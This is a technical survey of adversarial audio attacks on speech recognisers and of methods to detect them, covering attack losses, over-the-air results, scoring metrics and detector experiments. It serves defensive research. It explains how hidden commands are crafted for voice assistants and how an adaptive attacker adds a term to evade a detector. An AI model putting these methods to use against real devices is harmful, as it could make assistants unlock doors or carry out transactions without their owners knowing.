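# Detecting Adversarial Examples in Speech Recognition: Methods and Open Problems

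## How speech recognisers are attacked and how detectors are scored

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) programs, or recognisers, turn recorded speech into text. They take dictation, caption meetings and pass spoken commands to voice assistants. Nearly all of them now use neural networks, which are functions with many numerical parameters that engineers tune on transcribed recordings. A small, calculated change to a neural network's input can produce a large error in its output, a weakness that researchers first studied closely in image classifiers. An audio adversarial example is a recording that someone has altered in this way, often without a listener noticing, so that a recogniser transcribes something other than the words spoken.

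The danger is that a device may act on the resulting text. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems, gives the example of a home assistant that carries out bank transactions or unlocks a door in response to audio that sounds harmless to people. One defence is to build recognisers that withstand adversarial alterations. Another is a detector, which labels each incoming recording adversarial or benign. Benign audio is any audio, clean or noisy, that nobody has altered to deceive the recogniser. A detector only has to flag adversarial audio before the assistant acts; it need not work out the true words.

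### From waveform to text

Suppose someone says "turn on the light" and the recording lasts two seconds. At the common rate of 16,000 samples a second, the recogniser receives a list of 32,000 numbers, called the waveform. Typical software first picks out the stretches that contain speech and filters out high frequencies that carry little speech. It then cuts the waveform into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds, or 320 samples, which are short enough that the sound hardly changes within each one.

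Each frame goes through a Fourier transform, which gives the energy at each frequency. Human hearing separates low frequencies more finely than high ones, so the software groups these energies into bands spaced on the mel scale. This scale converts a frequency f in hertz to 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700), so the range from 0 to 1,000 hertz spans about 1,000 mels and the range from 7,000 to 8,000 hertz only about 138. The software then takes the logarithm of each band's energy, because the ear also judges loudness roughly logarithmically. The result is a mel spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and frequency bands along the other. Some recognisers work from the spectrogram, while others apply a discrete cosine transform to it and keep only the components that hold most of the information, called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs).

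A neural network then converts the features into a token distribution for each time step, which gives a probability for every character or word piece that might belong there. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes this step in DeepSpeech, a recogniser that Mozilla released in an open version. DeepSpeech processes 50 frames a second and assigns probabilities to 28 symbols (26 letters, the space and a "blank"), so the two-second command yields a table of 100 rows and 28 columns.

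Decoding turns that table into a sentence. A spoken sound usually lasts longer than a frame, so the same letter fills several rows, and the decoder has to collapse the repeats. In the scheme that DeepSpeech uses, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the rule is to merge identical neighbours and then delete the blanks: "l l – i g g – h t" becomes "light". Many different paths through the table collapse to the same phrase, and the probability of a phrase p is the sum over all of them:

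Pr(p) = Σ_π Π_i y_i(π_i)

Here π is a path that collapses to p, and y_i(π_i) is the probability the network assigns to the path's symbol in row i. There are too many possible phrases to check them all, so decoders use approximations. Greedy decoding picks the most likely symbol in each row and collapses the result. Beam search carries several candidate texts forward and keeps the best.

Kaldi, an open-source toolkit that appears in many of the attack papers, is a hybrid system in which a network estimates probabilities for fragments of speech sounds and a separate graph of pronunciations and grammar assembles the fragments into words. Encoder-decoder models such as Google's Lingvo output one token at a time, each depending on the tokens before it. All of these recognisers compute probabilities of some kind from the sound and use them to choose the text, so an attacker who wants a different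 text has to shift those probabilities until the recogniser chooses it.

### What makes a recording adversarial

Write f for the recogniser, x for the original waveform and y = f(x) for its transcript. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, a second list of numbers as long as x. In a targeted attack the attacker has picked a text ŷ in advance and needs

f(x + δ) = ŷ, with ŷ ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The symbol ‖δ‖ stands for the size of the perturbation, often the largest change to any single sample, and ε is the limit on it. An untargeted attack only aims to make the transcript wrong, but Carlini and Wagner point out that an error as small as "test sentense" for "test sentence" does the attacker little good. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires the two transcripts to differ by more than a set character error rate, a measure explained below. The limit ε is meant to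 keep listeners from noticing the perturbation, but the largest change to a sample is only a rough guide to whether they will.

To find δ, most attackers minimise a loss with two parts. In the notation of Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023), in *DistriBlock*, it reads

l(x, δ, ŷ) = l_t(f(x + δ), ŷ) + c · l_a(x, δ).

The task loss l_t falls as the target text becomes more probable. For a CTC recogniser, it is the negative logarithm of Pr(ŷ). The acoustic loss l_a rises as the perturbation becomes louder or easier to hear, and c sets the balance between the two losses. Like training, the attack uses gradient descent, but it adjusts the recording while keeping the network's parameters fixed.

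The acoustic loss keeps shrinking the perturbation as long as the recogniser still outputs the target text, so a finished example tends to lie just inside the region where the recogniser outputs that text. Many detectors depend on this. Carlini and Wagner found that faint random noise, too weak to change the transcript of an ordinary recording, destroyed the target text of their quietest examples. But they also made examples that survived random noise by allowing a perturbation roughly 10 decibels louder, and examples that survived MP3 compression by allowing one about 15 decibels louder.

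### The attacks that detectors face in tests

Published evaluations of detectors repeatedly use the same few attacks from 2018 and 2019. Some are white-box, meaning that the attacker has the recogniser's parameters and can compute gradients through it. Others are black-box, meaning that the attacker can only submit audio and observe the output.

Carlini and Wagner developed the standard white-box attack. They took 100 recordings, chose ten incorrect target sentences for each, and made DeepSpeech output the exact target every time. The perturbation was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, which they compare to the difference between a quiet room and a person talking in it. They could also make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as a sentence or output nothing for speech.

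Even a quiet perturbation can be audible. A loud sound hides fainter ones at nearby frequencies, an effect called masking, which MP3 encoders use to decide what to discard. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) uses the same hearing thresholds to steer the perturbation into masked regions. The attack succeeded against Kaldi in up to 98% of cases, and listeners who transcribed the altered audio still wrote down the original words. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) attacks Lingvo in a similar way, with an acoustic loss that counts only the part of the perturbation above the masking threshold. It produced the target sentence in all 1,000 trials.

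Their listening tests show that the masked perturbation is hard to notice in a single clip but not fully imperceptible when listeners can compare the clip with its original. When asked whether a single clip contained any background noise, listeners said yes for 19% of clean clips, 23% of masked adversarial clips and 66% of clips made with the older Carlini and Wagner method. When they could compare a masked clip with its original, they picked the original as the more natural one 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

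Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, attacked a recogniser without access to its parameters. Their genetic algorithm starts with many slightly noisy copies of a clip, keeps and recombines the copies that the recogniser scores highest for the target, and repeats. They chose it partly because they believed that slope-based methods could not work through the feature-extraction steps, but Carlini and Wagner computed slopes through those steps in the same month. The genetic attack produced the target 87% of the time, but on the far easier problem of one-second clips of single words, such as "yes" and "stop", with only a handful of possible answers. Detector papers sometimes modify the attack. Pizarro and colleagues, for instance, run it as an untargeted attack on full sentences.

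All these methods compute a new perturbation for each recording. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, instead looked for a single sound that would spoil the transcript of almost any speech it was added to. Their universal perturbation, about 32 decibels quieter than the speech, changed the DeepSpeech transcript by more than half its length for 89% of the recordings not used to construct it. A somewhat louder version did the same to a quite different recogniser, based on WaveNet, in 63% of cases. However, the attacker cannot choose the resulting text.

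In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid commands such as "open the front door" in pop songs. They played two of these commands through loudspeakers, recorded them on a phone 1.5 metres away, and passed the recordings to Kaldi. It recognised between 60% and 96% of the command, depending on the loudspeaker and the command. None of the 204 survey participants made out a command in any song. On average, 65% of them noticed something abnormal in the versions built for loudspeakers, but many blamed the equipment.

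Kenansville, named after the Florida town that a recogniser reported when it received the words "no evil", adds nothing at all. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, started from the hypothesis that recognisers depend on parts of speech that people do not need. Their attack splits the audio into components, discards weak ones and puts the rest back together. It needs fewer than 15 queries to the recogniser, its examples carry over to systems that the attacker has never queried, and the altered audio still works after a trip through a mobile phone network. For detectors it is an awkward test case, because a method that searches for added noise has none to find. (In the formula, δ is then simply whatever the attacker took away.)

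An attack that works when someone uploads the audio file may fail "over the air", when a loudspeaker plays the audio in a room and a microphone records it. The table shows which attacks have worked over the air.

| Attack | Goal | Access to the recogniser | Route by which it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Targeted | White-box | File only; fails over the air |
| Alzantot and colleagues (genetic) | Targeted; later also untargeted | Black-box | File; not tried over the air |
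| Schönherr and colleagues (masking) | Targeted | White-box | File |
| Qin and colleagues (masking) | Targeted | White-box | File; partly in simulated rooms |
| Neekhara and colleagues (universal) | Untargeted | White-box | File |
| Yuan and colleagues (CommanderSong) | Targeted | White-box | File and over the air |
| Abdullah and colleagues (Kenansville) | Untargeted | Black-box | File and telephone network |

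Attacks are harder to hide when they must work outside the laboratory. When Qin and colleagues made their masked examples robust enough for simulated rooms, the success rate fell to about 50%, and listeners reported noise in 83% of the clips. *Imperio* (2019) attacked Kaldi by playing audio in real rooms whose acoustics were unknown when the attack was computed.

These experiments and most of the recognisers in them are now dated. Attackers now target OpenAI's recogniser Whisper, language models that take audio directly, and models such as wav2vec 2.0, which learns from unlabelled speech before it is trained to transcribe. Making an attack work when it is played through the air remains difficult. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, got the exact target text in four of ten playbacks at best, and the perturbation was still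 audible as noise.

### What the attacker knows

Abdullah and colleagues place a grey-box attacker, who knows some stages of the recogniser but not others, between the white-box and black-box attackers. They also add a "no-box" attacker, who cannot even send queries. A person who wants to defeat the automatic transcription of phone calls is in this last position, because they can access neither the system nor its output.

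All of this concerns the recogniser. Knowledge of the detector is a separate matter, and for judging detectors it weighs more. An attacker who ignores the detector computes δ against the recogniser alone and sends off the result. Hussain and colleagues call this the "zero-knowledge" setting and regard a defence that has passed only this test as offering the bare minimum of security. An adaptive attacker knows the detector, wholly or in part, and designs the recording to pass it. The change to the loss is small. Pizarro and colleagues write the adaptive version as

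(1 − α) · l(x, δ, ŷ) + α · l_s(x),

where l_s measures how far the detector's reading of the recording lies from its usual reading on benign speech, and α sets how much weight evasion receives. The attacker now wants three things from one perturbation: the target text, a low volume and an ordinary appearance to the detector. A good detector makes these hard to have together, so that evasion costs the attacker volume or success. A score earned against attackers who had never heard of the detector gives no idea of that cost.

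### How the scores work

Texts first. The word error rate (WER) counts the word substitutions S, deletions D and insertions I that turn a reference text into the transcript, and divides by the number N of words in the reference:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

The character error rate (CER) is calculated in the same way, but with characters instead of words. For example, changing "turn on the light" to "turn on a light" takes one substitution and two deletions, an edit distance of 3. The longer text has 17 characters, counting spaces, so the CER is 3/17, or 0.18. One word in four differs, so the WER is 0.25. Papers differ in which text's length they divide by. Hussain and colleagues use the longer text, which keeps the CER at or below 1. Neekhara and colleagues use the original transcript, and their universal perturbation reaches an average CER of 1.11, which would be impossible if they divided by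 the longer text. A threshold of 0.5 therefore means different things in the two papers.

How to read a WER also depends on the reference text. A low WER means that the attack worked when the reference is the attacker's target, but that it failed when the reference is the original transcript. Definitions of success vary too. Carlini and Wagner accept only an exact match with the target, whereas Yuan and colleagues count the share of the command's words that Kaldi gets right.

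Some untargeted adversarial examples do relatively little damage. In tests by Pizarro and colleagues, the genetic attack on an English transformer recogniser produced a WER of 17.8%, measured against the recogniser's output on clean audio. Ordinary added noise raised the same recogniser's WER against the true text from 3.1% to 11.9%. The comparison is loose because the two figures use different references, but a detector that misses such an example lets through an error not much worse than those caused by ordinary noise.

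The loudness of a perturbation usually appears as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels,

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(P_x / P_δ),

with P_x the power of the original audio and P_δ that of the perturbation. A higher value means a quieter perturbation; at 20 decibels it has a hundredth of the recording's power. When CommanderSong went straight into Kaldi as a file, its SNR was 14 to 18.6 decibels, so the perturbation had at most 4% of the song's power. For the loudspeaker versions the SNR dropped to between 1.3 and 1.7 decibels, which works out at roughly 70%. Carlini and Wagner use a different figure, the peak of the perturbation relative to the peak of the recording, which comes out negative: their −31 decibels means a peak about 3% as high. Neither number measures audibility. On the same English transformer, the masking attack had an SNR of 37.7 decibels against 53.5 for the Carlini and Wagner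 attack. By this measure the perturbation that is designed to be harder to hear is the louder of the two.

A typical detector gives each recording a score, with higher values for more suspicious audio, and flags everything above a threshold. Its performance is measured by the true positive rate, which is the share of adversarial examples it flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of benign recordings it flags. For example, if three adversarial recordings score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three benign ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, a detector with a threshold of 0.6 catches two of the three attacks and raises no false alarms. With a threshold of 0.3, it catches all three attacks but also flags one benign recording.

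Moving the threshold across its range traces a curve of the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is 0.5 for a detector that guesses at random and 1.0 for one that separates the two classes perfectly. It also equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial recording scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. In the example, the adversarial recording scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

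Researchers can compute the AUROC without choosing a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors on the same recordings. A detector in a working product, however, needs a threshold. If a household gives its assistant 20 commands a day, a false positive rate of 5% means about one wrongly refused command a day, and most households would switch the detector off within a week. Two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of attacks at the low false positive rates people would tolerate, so the share caught at those rates is a more useful measure.

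## How detection methods are classified

Every detector depends on some measurable difference between adversarial and benign audio. The three main families of methods measure that difference in the sound, in the workings of the recogniser, or in how small changes affect the transcript. Classifying detectors this way shows what an adaptive attacker would have to hide.

### Three families

Some detectors examine only the recording, not the recogniser. Their designers assume that a perturbation leaves a trace in the waveform or spectrum, even when listeners can't hear it, and that a classifier can learn to recognise that trace. In 2020, for example, Samizade and colleagues trained a convolutional network, which picks out local patterns in its input, on the spectral features of benign and adversarial clips. *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications*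 (Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2022) reports that the network detected the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues with about 100% accuracy. That attack alters one-word commands, so the result is weak evidence that the network would detect attacks on full sentences or attacks that leave a different trace. Huynh and colleagues also object that such classifiers must be built separately for each threat, which takes time and memory.

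Other detectors measure how the recogniser behaves. The attacker chooses the final text but usually places no limits on how the network arrives at it. The network's probability distributions over tokens may therefore be less sharply peaked than on ordinary speech, or its activations (the intermediate values inside the network) may be unusual. DistriBlock, the detector by Pizarro and colleagues, reduces a recording's token distributions to a few statistics and compares them with the usual values for ordinary speech. The recogniser computes these probabilities anyway, so the check adds very little work. But the defender needs access to them, so the method can't be used with a transcription service that returns only text.

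The last family needs nothing except transcripts. Since the attacker's target text is often fragile, a mild input transformation, such as compression or filtering, may destroy it. Benign speech should keep roughly the same transcript. Let x now be any incoming recording, f the recogniser, g the transformation and d a distance between two texts, such as the CER. WaveGuard, the detector by Hussain and colleagues, flags the recording when

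d(f(x), f(g(x))) > τ,

where τ is the threshold. Noise flooding, a method by Rajaratnam and Kalita, works the other way round. It adds random noise until the recogniser's output changes, and flags recordings that need unusually little.

### Checks that leave the sound alone

Two well-known methods compare transcripts without transforming the audio. Yang and colleagues proposed one of them, temporal dependency, in 2018. The recogniser transcribes the first part of a recording by itself, and the detector compares the result with the matching part of the full transcript. In benign speech the two should nearly agree. The other is the multi-recogniser check, of which MVP-EARS (2019) is the standard example: several recognisers transcribe the same recording, and a classifier decides from the similarity of their transcripts whether the recording is adversarial. In the notation above, the two methods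 measure

d(f(x)₁..ₖ, f(x₁..ₖ)) and d(f(x), f₂(x)),

where x₁..ₖ is the first part of the recording, f(x)₁..ₖ the corresponding part of the full transcript, and f₂ another recogniser.

These three methods are arguably variants of WaveGuard. They all fit the general "N-version" strategy, in which the defender varies either the input or the recogniser's components and treats disagreement between the outputs as a warning. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes this strategy.

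Cross-checks should still form a separate group because they rely on a different weakness. Transformations expose perturbations that do not survive distortion, while cross-checks expose those that work only on one recogniser or only on the whole recording. An attacker can help a perturbation survive distortion by making it louder, as Carlini and Wagner did for MP3 compression, but extra loudness does not by itself make the attack work on another recogniser or on half a sentence.

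Researchers disagree about how well attacks transfer from one recogniser to another. Abdullah and colleagues found that examples computed by optimisation almost never transfer, even between networks with the same architecture, training data and random seed. Chen and colleagues replied that such examples fit one model too narrowly, and made more robust ones against an early version of DeepSpeech. Of 92 examples carrying the phrase "turn off the light", 87 also fooled Microsoft's speech service, but none fooled the next two versions of DeepSpeech. Of 141 carrying "where is my car", 140 fooled the newer versions and 120 fooled Microsoft's service. The perturbations were loud, with an SNR between about 5 and 12 decibels for the second phrase. An attack can therefore pass a multi-recogniser check, though with more noise, and a defender cannot assume that the recogniser least like the first will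 be the best one to compare it with.

The same group includes detectors that compare successive queries. According to Abdullah and colleagues, black-box attacks that search by trial and error need hundreds of thousands of queries to produce a single adversarial recording. A service that keeps its users' recent recordings could therefore look for long runs of nearly identical ones.

| Family | Measurement | Adversarial examples for training | Access to the recogniser | Extra passes through a recogniser | Typical method |
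|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace in the audio | Waveform or spectral features | Usually needed | None | None; one pass through a separate classifier | Convolutional network on spectral features (Samizade and colleagues) |
| Unusual behaviour in the recogniser | Token distributions or activations | Optional; benign speech can supply the norm | Token probabilities or internal values | Usually none | DistriBlock (Pizarro and colleagues) |
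| Unstable transcript | Distance between transcripts before and after a transformation | Only to tune the threshold, if at all | Transcripts | One per transformation | WaveGuard (Hussain and colleagues) |
| Cross-checks | Agreement between segments, recognisers or queries | Optional for segments; usual where a classifier judges the agreement | Transcripts; for queries, a record of past audio | One per segment or added recogniser; none for queries | Temporal dependency (Yang and colleagues) |

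Some methods, such as dropout uncertainty, do not fit neatly into the table. In this method, the defender transcribes the recording several times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measures how much the results vary. It belongs with the methods that examine the recogniser's behaviour because it leaves the audio unchanged, but it needs as many passes as a transformation method and may also compare transcripts.

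### How surveys divide the field

Published surveys rarely sort detectors by what they measure. Even the two "systematisation of knowledge" (SoK) papers, a genre in security research, have little in common. Abdullah and colleagues grade each defence on practical criteria, including whether it withstands an adaptive attacker, how much extra effort or audible distortion it forces on the attacker, whether it needs additional hardware and at what distance it works. Their table has only five entries, of which four are methods for telling a live speaker from a loudspeaker. The fifth is temporal dependency, which they say stops only attackers who are unaware of it. They also hold that a strong defence should not rely on a machine-learning model, because an attacker can fool that model too. This criterion excludes a trained audio classifier but allows a fixed threshold on the distance between two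 transcripts, even though a neural network produces the transcripts.

Chen and colleagues classify defences by where they operate. Of the 30 defences in their table, 10 operate ahead of the microphone's electronics, 15 between the microphone and the recogniser, and 5 inside the recogniser. This is convenient for engineers who need to know where to install a defence. But the middle group combines methods as different as input transformations, separate detection networks and multi-recogniser checks, and a detector that reads activations is grouped with adversarial training, which is not a detection method.

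*Adversarial Attack and Defense on Deep Neural Network-Based Voice Processing Systems* (2021) classifies defences by what they deliver. A "complete" defence recovers the right text, whereas detection is "incomplete" because the recogniser would still output the wrong text. The overview describes detection as a two-way classification problem and lists convolutional networks, dropout uncertainty and multi-recogniser checks together. The label "incomplete" understates the value of detection for a voice assistant that can refuse a suspicious command, but it fits a captioning service, whose users still need the words.

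The division by Huynh and colleagues is the hardest to square with the table above. They separate reactive defences, which raise an alarm, from proactive ones, which strengthen the recogniser beforehand, and then split each in two. Three methods that all disturb the audio and watch the result land in three different boxes:

- A detector by Rajaratnam and colleagues, which uses filtering and compression, counts as "adversarial detecting", along with the convolutional network.
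- Noise flooding counts as "network verification".
- A method by Tamura and colleagues, which down-samples and denoises the audio and rejects it if the transcript changes too much, counts as "robustifying" the model, on the proactive side.

The "network verification" category also includes a detector by Ma and colleagues that checks whether a speaker's voice matches the accompanying video, which is closer to a cross-check. Huynh and colleagues give this detector and noise flooding the same precision (the share of flagged recordings that really are adversarial), 91.8%, and the same recall (the true positive rate), 93.5%. Two unrelated methods tested on different data are unlikely to match to the decimal on both measures, so either pair of figures is worth checking in the original paper before citing it.

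Li and Xue (2023) wrote *Defense Mechanisms Against Audio Adversarial Attacks* because they saw a lack of surveys centred on defences. It covers both speech recognition and speaker recognition, which identifies who is talking. The most recent of these surveys, *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), reviews more than 500 papers on robots and other machines that act in the physical world, and gives speech a few paragraphs. It distinguishes moderation of the input from moderation of the output. Yang and colleagues' paper appears under both headings because it tested ways of cleaning the audio as well as temporal dependency. MVP-EARS falls under output. The input heading covers the convolutional detector and a program that cleans audio, as well as AntiFake, which adds protective noise to a person's recordings so that others cannot clone the voice.

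Success rates within one of these categories may therefore measure different things, such as a detector's true positive rate, a cleaned transcript's error rate, or some other quantity. The categories also obscure the most relevant similarity, which is that an attack able to survive one transformation has a fair chance of surviving others.

### Where detection ends

Purification means cleaning the input so that the recogniser outputs the right words. AudioPure (2023) does this with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise step by step. Purification overlaps with detection because a large change in the transcript after cleaning suggests that the input may be adversarial. *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition* uses diffusion models for both purification and detection on full sentences.

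Robust training changes the recogniser so that perturbations have less effect, most often by including adversarial examples in the training data. Abdullah and colleagues warn that this can lower accuracy on ordinary speech, making errors more likely for every user on every command. A separate detector does not change the transcripts and inconveniences users only when it raises a false alarm.

Liveness and replay detection determine whether a sound came from a person or a loudspeaker. This helps against attacks played in a room but not against uploaded files, and it would also reject a harmless recording that someone plays aloud. The range of these methods can also be too short. In their table, Abdullah and colleagues list one method that works at 6 centimetres and another that works at 5 metres, and they put the longest distance across an average American room at about 20 feet (6 metres).

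Deepfake detection looks for synthetic or cloned speech. A cloned voice that says "unlock the door" may be transcribed accurately, since the deception is about who is speaking. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) covers this related field, where attacks target systems that verify identities.

To plant a backdoor, an attacker tampers with the recogniser itself, usually during training, so that a chosen trigger sound later produces a wrong output. The defender has to inspect the model or its training data as well as incoming audio. Li and colleagues found no dedicated defence against backdoors in speech recognisers.

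### What divides the families

How an attacker can use knowledge of the detector depends on the type of detector. If the detector is a neural network, the attacker can compute gradients through it and lower the detector's score along with the rest of the loss. If the detector uses a transformation or a second recogniser, the attacker must find one perturbation that works under several conditions at once. This should make the perturbation louder, though only experiments can show by how much.

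Trained classifiers should have the most difficulty with unfamiliar attacks, since a network trained to detect the traces of one attack algorithm may miss those of another. Methods that need only benign speech avoid this problem, but they still assume that every attack disturbs the recogniser or produces a transcript that changes easily. The Kenansville attack, which removes parts of the sound and still works over a telephone network, casts doubt on that assumption.

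False alarms have different causes in each family. Background noise or a cheap microphone can leave traces that resemble a perturbation. A strong accent can make the recogniser less certain, and even slight filtering may change the transcript of mumbled speech. Temporal dependency checks can wrongly flag recordings cut in the middle of a word, and multi-recogniser checks can wrongly flag recordings containing names that two products spell differently.

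Newer models change what a detector can measure. A threshold fitted to DeepSpeech's 28 symbols does not apply to a recogniser with tens of thousands of word pieces, and a recogniser that rarely errs on noisy audio may also give steadier transcripts under attack. Audio-language models can act on speech without transcribing it. When they do, a detector that compares transcripts has to compare answers or actions instead, and these can vary between runs even on unmodified audio.

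## Detectors that examine the audio signal

Because a detector of this kind does not use the recogniser, a company could in principle use the same one with DeepSpeech, Whisper or an audio-language model, and reject a recording before the recogniser runs. There are good reasons to expect a perturbation to leave a trace in the sound. Trained classifiers find this trace almost every time if their training data included the attack, but some do no better than chance on other attacks.

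### Where the noise shows

Speech has pauses between words, and most of its energy is at low frequencies. The noise an attack adds often follows neither pattern. Rajaratnam and Kalita point out in *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition* (2018) that adversarial noise is not confined to a particular frequency band, while much of the information in speech is at low frequencies. Noise too faint to notice under a vowel can therefore be the loudest sound in a pause, or near 8,000 hertz, the highest frequency that a recording with 16,000 samples a second can contain.

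In *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems*, Chen (2022) gives an example in which an adversarial perturbation stands out more in a pause than in speech. The attack, FAKEBOB, targets speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to a registered user. It changes each sample of the waveform by at most 0.002. While the person is talking, the waveform swings between −0.27 and 0.22, which hides the change. In a pause, the original waveform stays below 0.0008, so the perturbation is louder than the original signal. The attack raises the energy above 7,000 hertz in that pause about 700-fold.

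Chen's detector, MEH-FEST, needs only one measurement. It cuts the recording into windows of 32 milliseconds, adds up the high-frequency energy in each, and keeps the smallest total:

E = min_m Σ_{k ≥ f_t} |S[k, m]|²

Here S[k, m] is the Fourier transform's value at frequency k in window m, and f_t is the frequency above which the detector starts counting. Taking the minimum finds a pause with little computation. The detector flags the recording if E exceeds u + 3σ, where u and σ are the mean and standard deviation of E over a set of trusted benign recordings, so setting the threshold requires no adversarial examples. Against FAKEBOB, the detector raised no false alarms and missed at most 0.053% of the adversarial recordings. Chen assumes that the recordings start out about equally noisy, but hiss from a cheap microphone would also raise E.

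MEH-FEST did much worse on attacks against a speech recogniser. *Multi-Spectrum Based Audio Adversarial Detection* (Li, Ma and Luo, 2022) tested it on three attacks on DeepSpeech, and it detected between 11% and 33% of the adversarial examples at a 5% false positive rate. One likely reason is that FAKEBOB moves the samples up or down by equal steps, which fills the recording with something close to white noise, whereas the Carlini and Wagner attack keeps shrinking its perturbation and may leave much less in the quietest window. A trained classifier is the natural next step if the trace is fainter or has a more complicated shape.

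### A convolutional network and its two datasets

Samizade, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection by Classification for Deep Speech Recognition*, train their convolutional network on MFCCs, with 40 coefficients per frame. The network needs inputs of one size, so they pad every recording with zeros to the length of the longest, 698 frames, which gives a grid of 40 by 698 numbers. A convolutional layer slides a small window, called a kernel, across the grid and computes the same weighted sum at every position. Each kernel is two by two, covering two neighbouring coefficients in two neighbouring frames. They chose this small size to make the network sensitive to slight local changes, because a perturbation consists almost entirely of such changes. The network has three convolutional layers, with 64, 64 and 32 kernels, and a pooling step after each one keeps only the largest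 value in each patch. A layer of 128 units then combines the remaining values, and two outputs classify the recording as benign or adversarial.

The adversarial examples in the training data came from two attacks. For the white-box set, the researchers ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, using recordings from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteers' speech. They attacked 100 short recordings (one to two seconds), 100 medium and 100 long (six to seven seconds) with three target sentences each, ranging from "Open all doors" to a 14-word restaurant booking. This gave 900 adversarial examples, to which they added 900 other, benign recordings. For the black-box set, they ran the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues on a model that recognises single spoken commands. They took 20 recordings of each of ten commands and targeted each recording at each of the other nine commands,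 which gave 1,800 adversarial examples, and added 1,800 benign ones.

A quarter of each set was used for testing, and adversarial examples made from the same original recording never appeared in both the training and test parts. When the attack was the same in training and testing, the network classified 99.3% of the white-box set and 98.4% of the black-box set correctly. A network trained only on the white-box attack classified 82.1% of the black-box set correctly. A network trained only on the black-box attack classified 48.8% of the white-box set correctly, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

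The 48.8% result is the clearest evidence for the objection that a trained detector learns only the traces left by one attack program. Another test also supports this objection. When Samizade and colleagues left one of the three target sentences out of training, accuracy on that sentence was still above 99%. The network had evidently learned something about how the attack works that didn't depend on the target sentence.

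However, the two datasets differ in source speech, victim model and recording length as well as in the attack. A one-second command fills only about a seventh of the padded grid, and the rest is zeros. A network trained on such commands is then tested on recordings of up to seven seconds, so some of the failure may come from the padding.

### More detail at high frequencies

In *Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition*, Nielsen and Tan (2022) used the same two datasets and removed the difference in length by cutting all recordings into blocks of 512 milliseconds. They then classified each block separately with a similar network.

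MFCCs use the mel scale, which emphasizes low frequencies. With 20 filters between 0 and 8,000 hertz, about seven fall in the lowest 1,000 hertz and only one in the highest 1,000. This suits speech recognition, but it loses detail at high frequencies, where a perturbation should stand out most. Nielsen and Tan therefore also reversed the filters, putting the narrow ones at the top of the range, and computed the coefficients as before. The table lists their AUROC for ordinary and reversed MFCCs alongside the accuracy that Samizade and colleagues reported.

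| Trained on | Tested on | Samizade and colleagues: accuracy | Nielsen and Tan: AUROC, ordinary MFCCs | Nielsen and Tan: AUROC, reversed MFCCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | White-box | 99.3% | 0.941 | 0.980 |
| Black-box | Black-box | 98.4% | 0.983 | 0.991 |
| White-box | Black-box | 82.1% | 0.576 | 0.946 |
| Black-box | White-box | 48.8% | 0.527 | 0.672 |
| Both | White-box | 95.5% | 0.964 | 0.989 |
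| Both | Black-box | 96.4% | 0.974 | 0.990 |

With ordinary MFCCs, cross-attack results remained poor even when all blocks had the same length. Training on the black-box attack still gave almost random results on the white-box one, so padding cannot be the whole explanation. Training on the white-box attack and testing on the black-box one had previously given 82.1% accuracy, but the AUROC was now 0.576, too low for any threshold to reach 82% on balanced data. Part of this drop may be because half a second of sound holds less evidence than a whole recording.

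The reversed filters provide the best evidence against the fingerprint objection in this group of experiments. When a detector is trained on white-box attacks and tested on black-box ones, they raise its score from 0.576 to 0.946. This suggests that both attacks leave something similar at high frequencies and that ordinary MFCCs largely discard it. But training on black-box attacks and testing on white-box ones gives only 0.672, and that result varied a good deal between training runs. The genetic black-box attack is more audible, so a network trained on it can perhaps succeed by looking for fairly loud noise, and then miss the quieter white-box perturbation.

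Training a detector on both attacks works well on both, although it lowered accuracy by two to four percentage points in Samizade and colleagues' measurements. This is a sensible remedy for known attacks, but it gives no assurance that the detector will catch a third.

Nielsen and Tan also tested whether attacks are easier to detect in pauses. They separated the speech in the white-box set from the pauses and trained a detector on each. The AUROC was 0.970 on pauses and 0.833 on speech with ordinary MFCCs, and 0.993 and 0.944 with reversed MFCCs. Even a detector trained only on speech did better on pauses (0.987) than on speech. The trace is therefore clearest in the pauses, as expected from the physical argument, although enough remains under the speech to be useful. Background noise fills the same pauses and high bands, and Nielsen and Tan found that it can greatly weaken detection.

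It is less clear why some attacks are easier to detect than others. Samizade and colleagues did slightly better on the white-box attack, which they attributed to its faint noise having a distinctive pattern, while the genetic attack resembles everyday noise. Nielsen and Tan used the same data but did better on the genetic attack, and suggested that this was because it is louder. Both explanations are plausible, but each group proposed its explanation after seeing its results.

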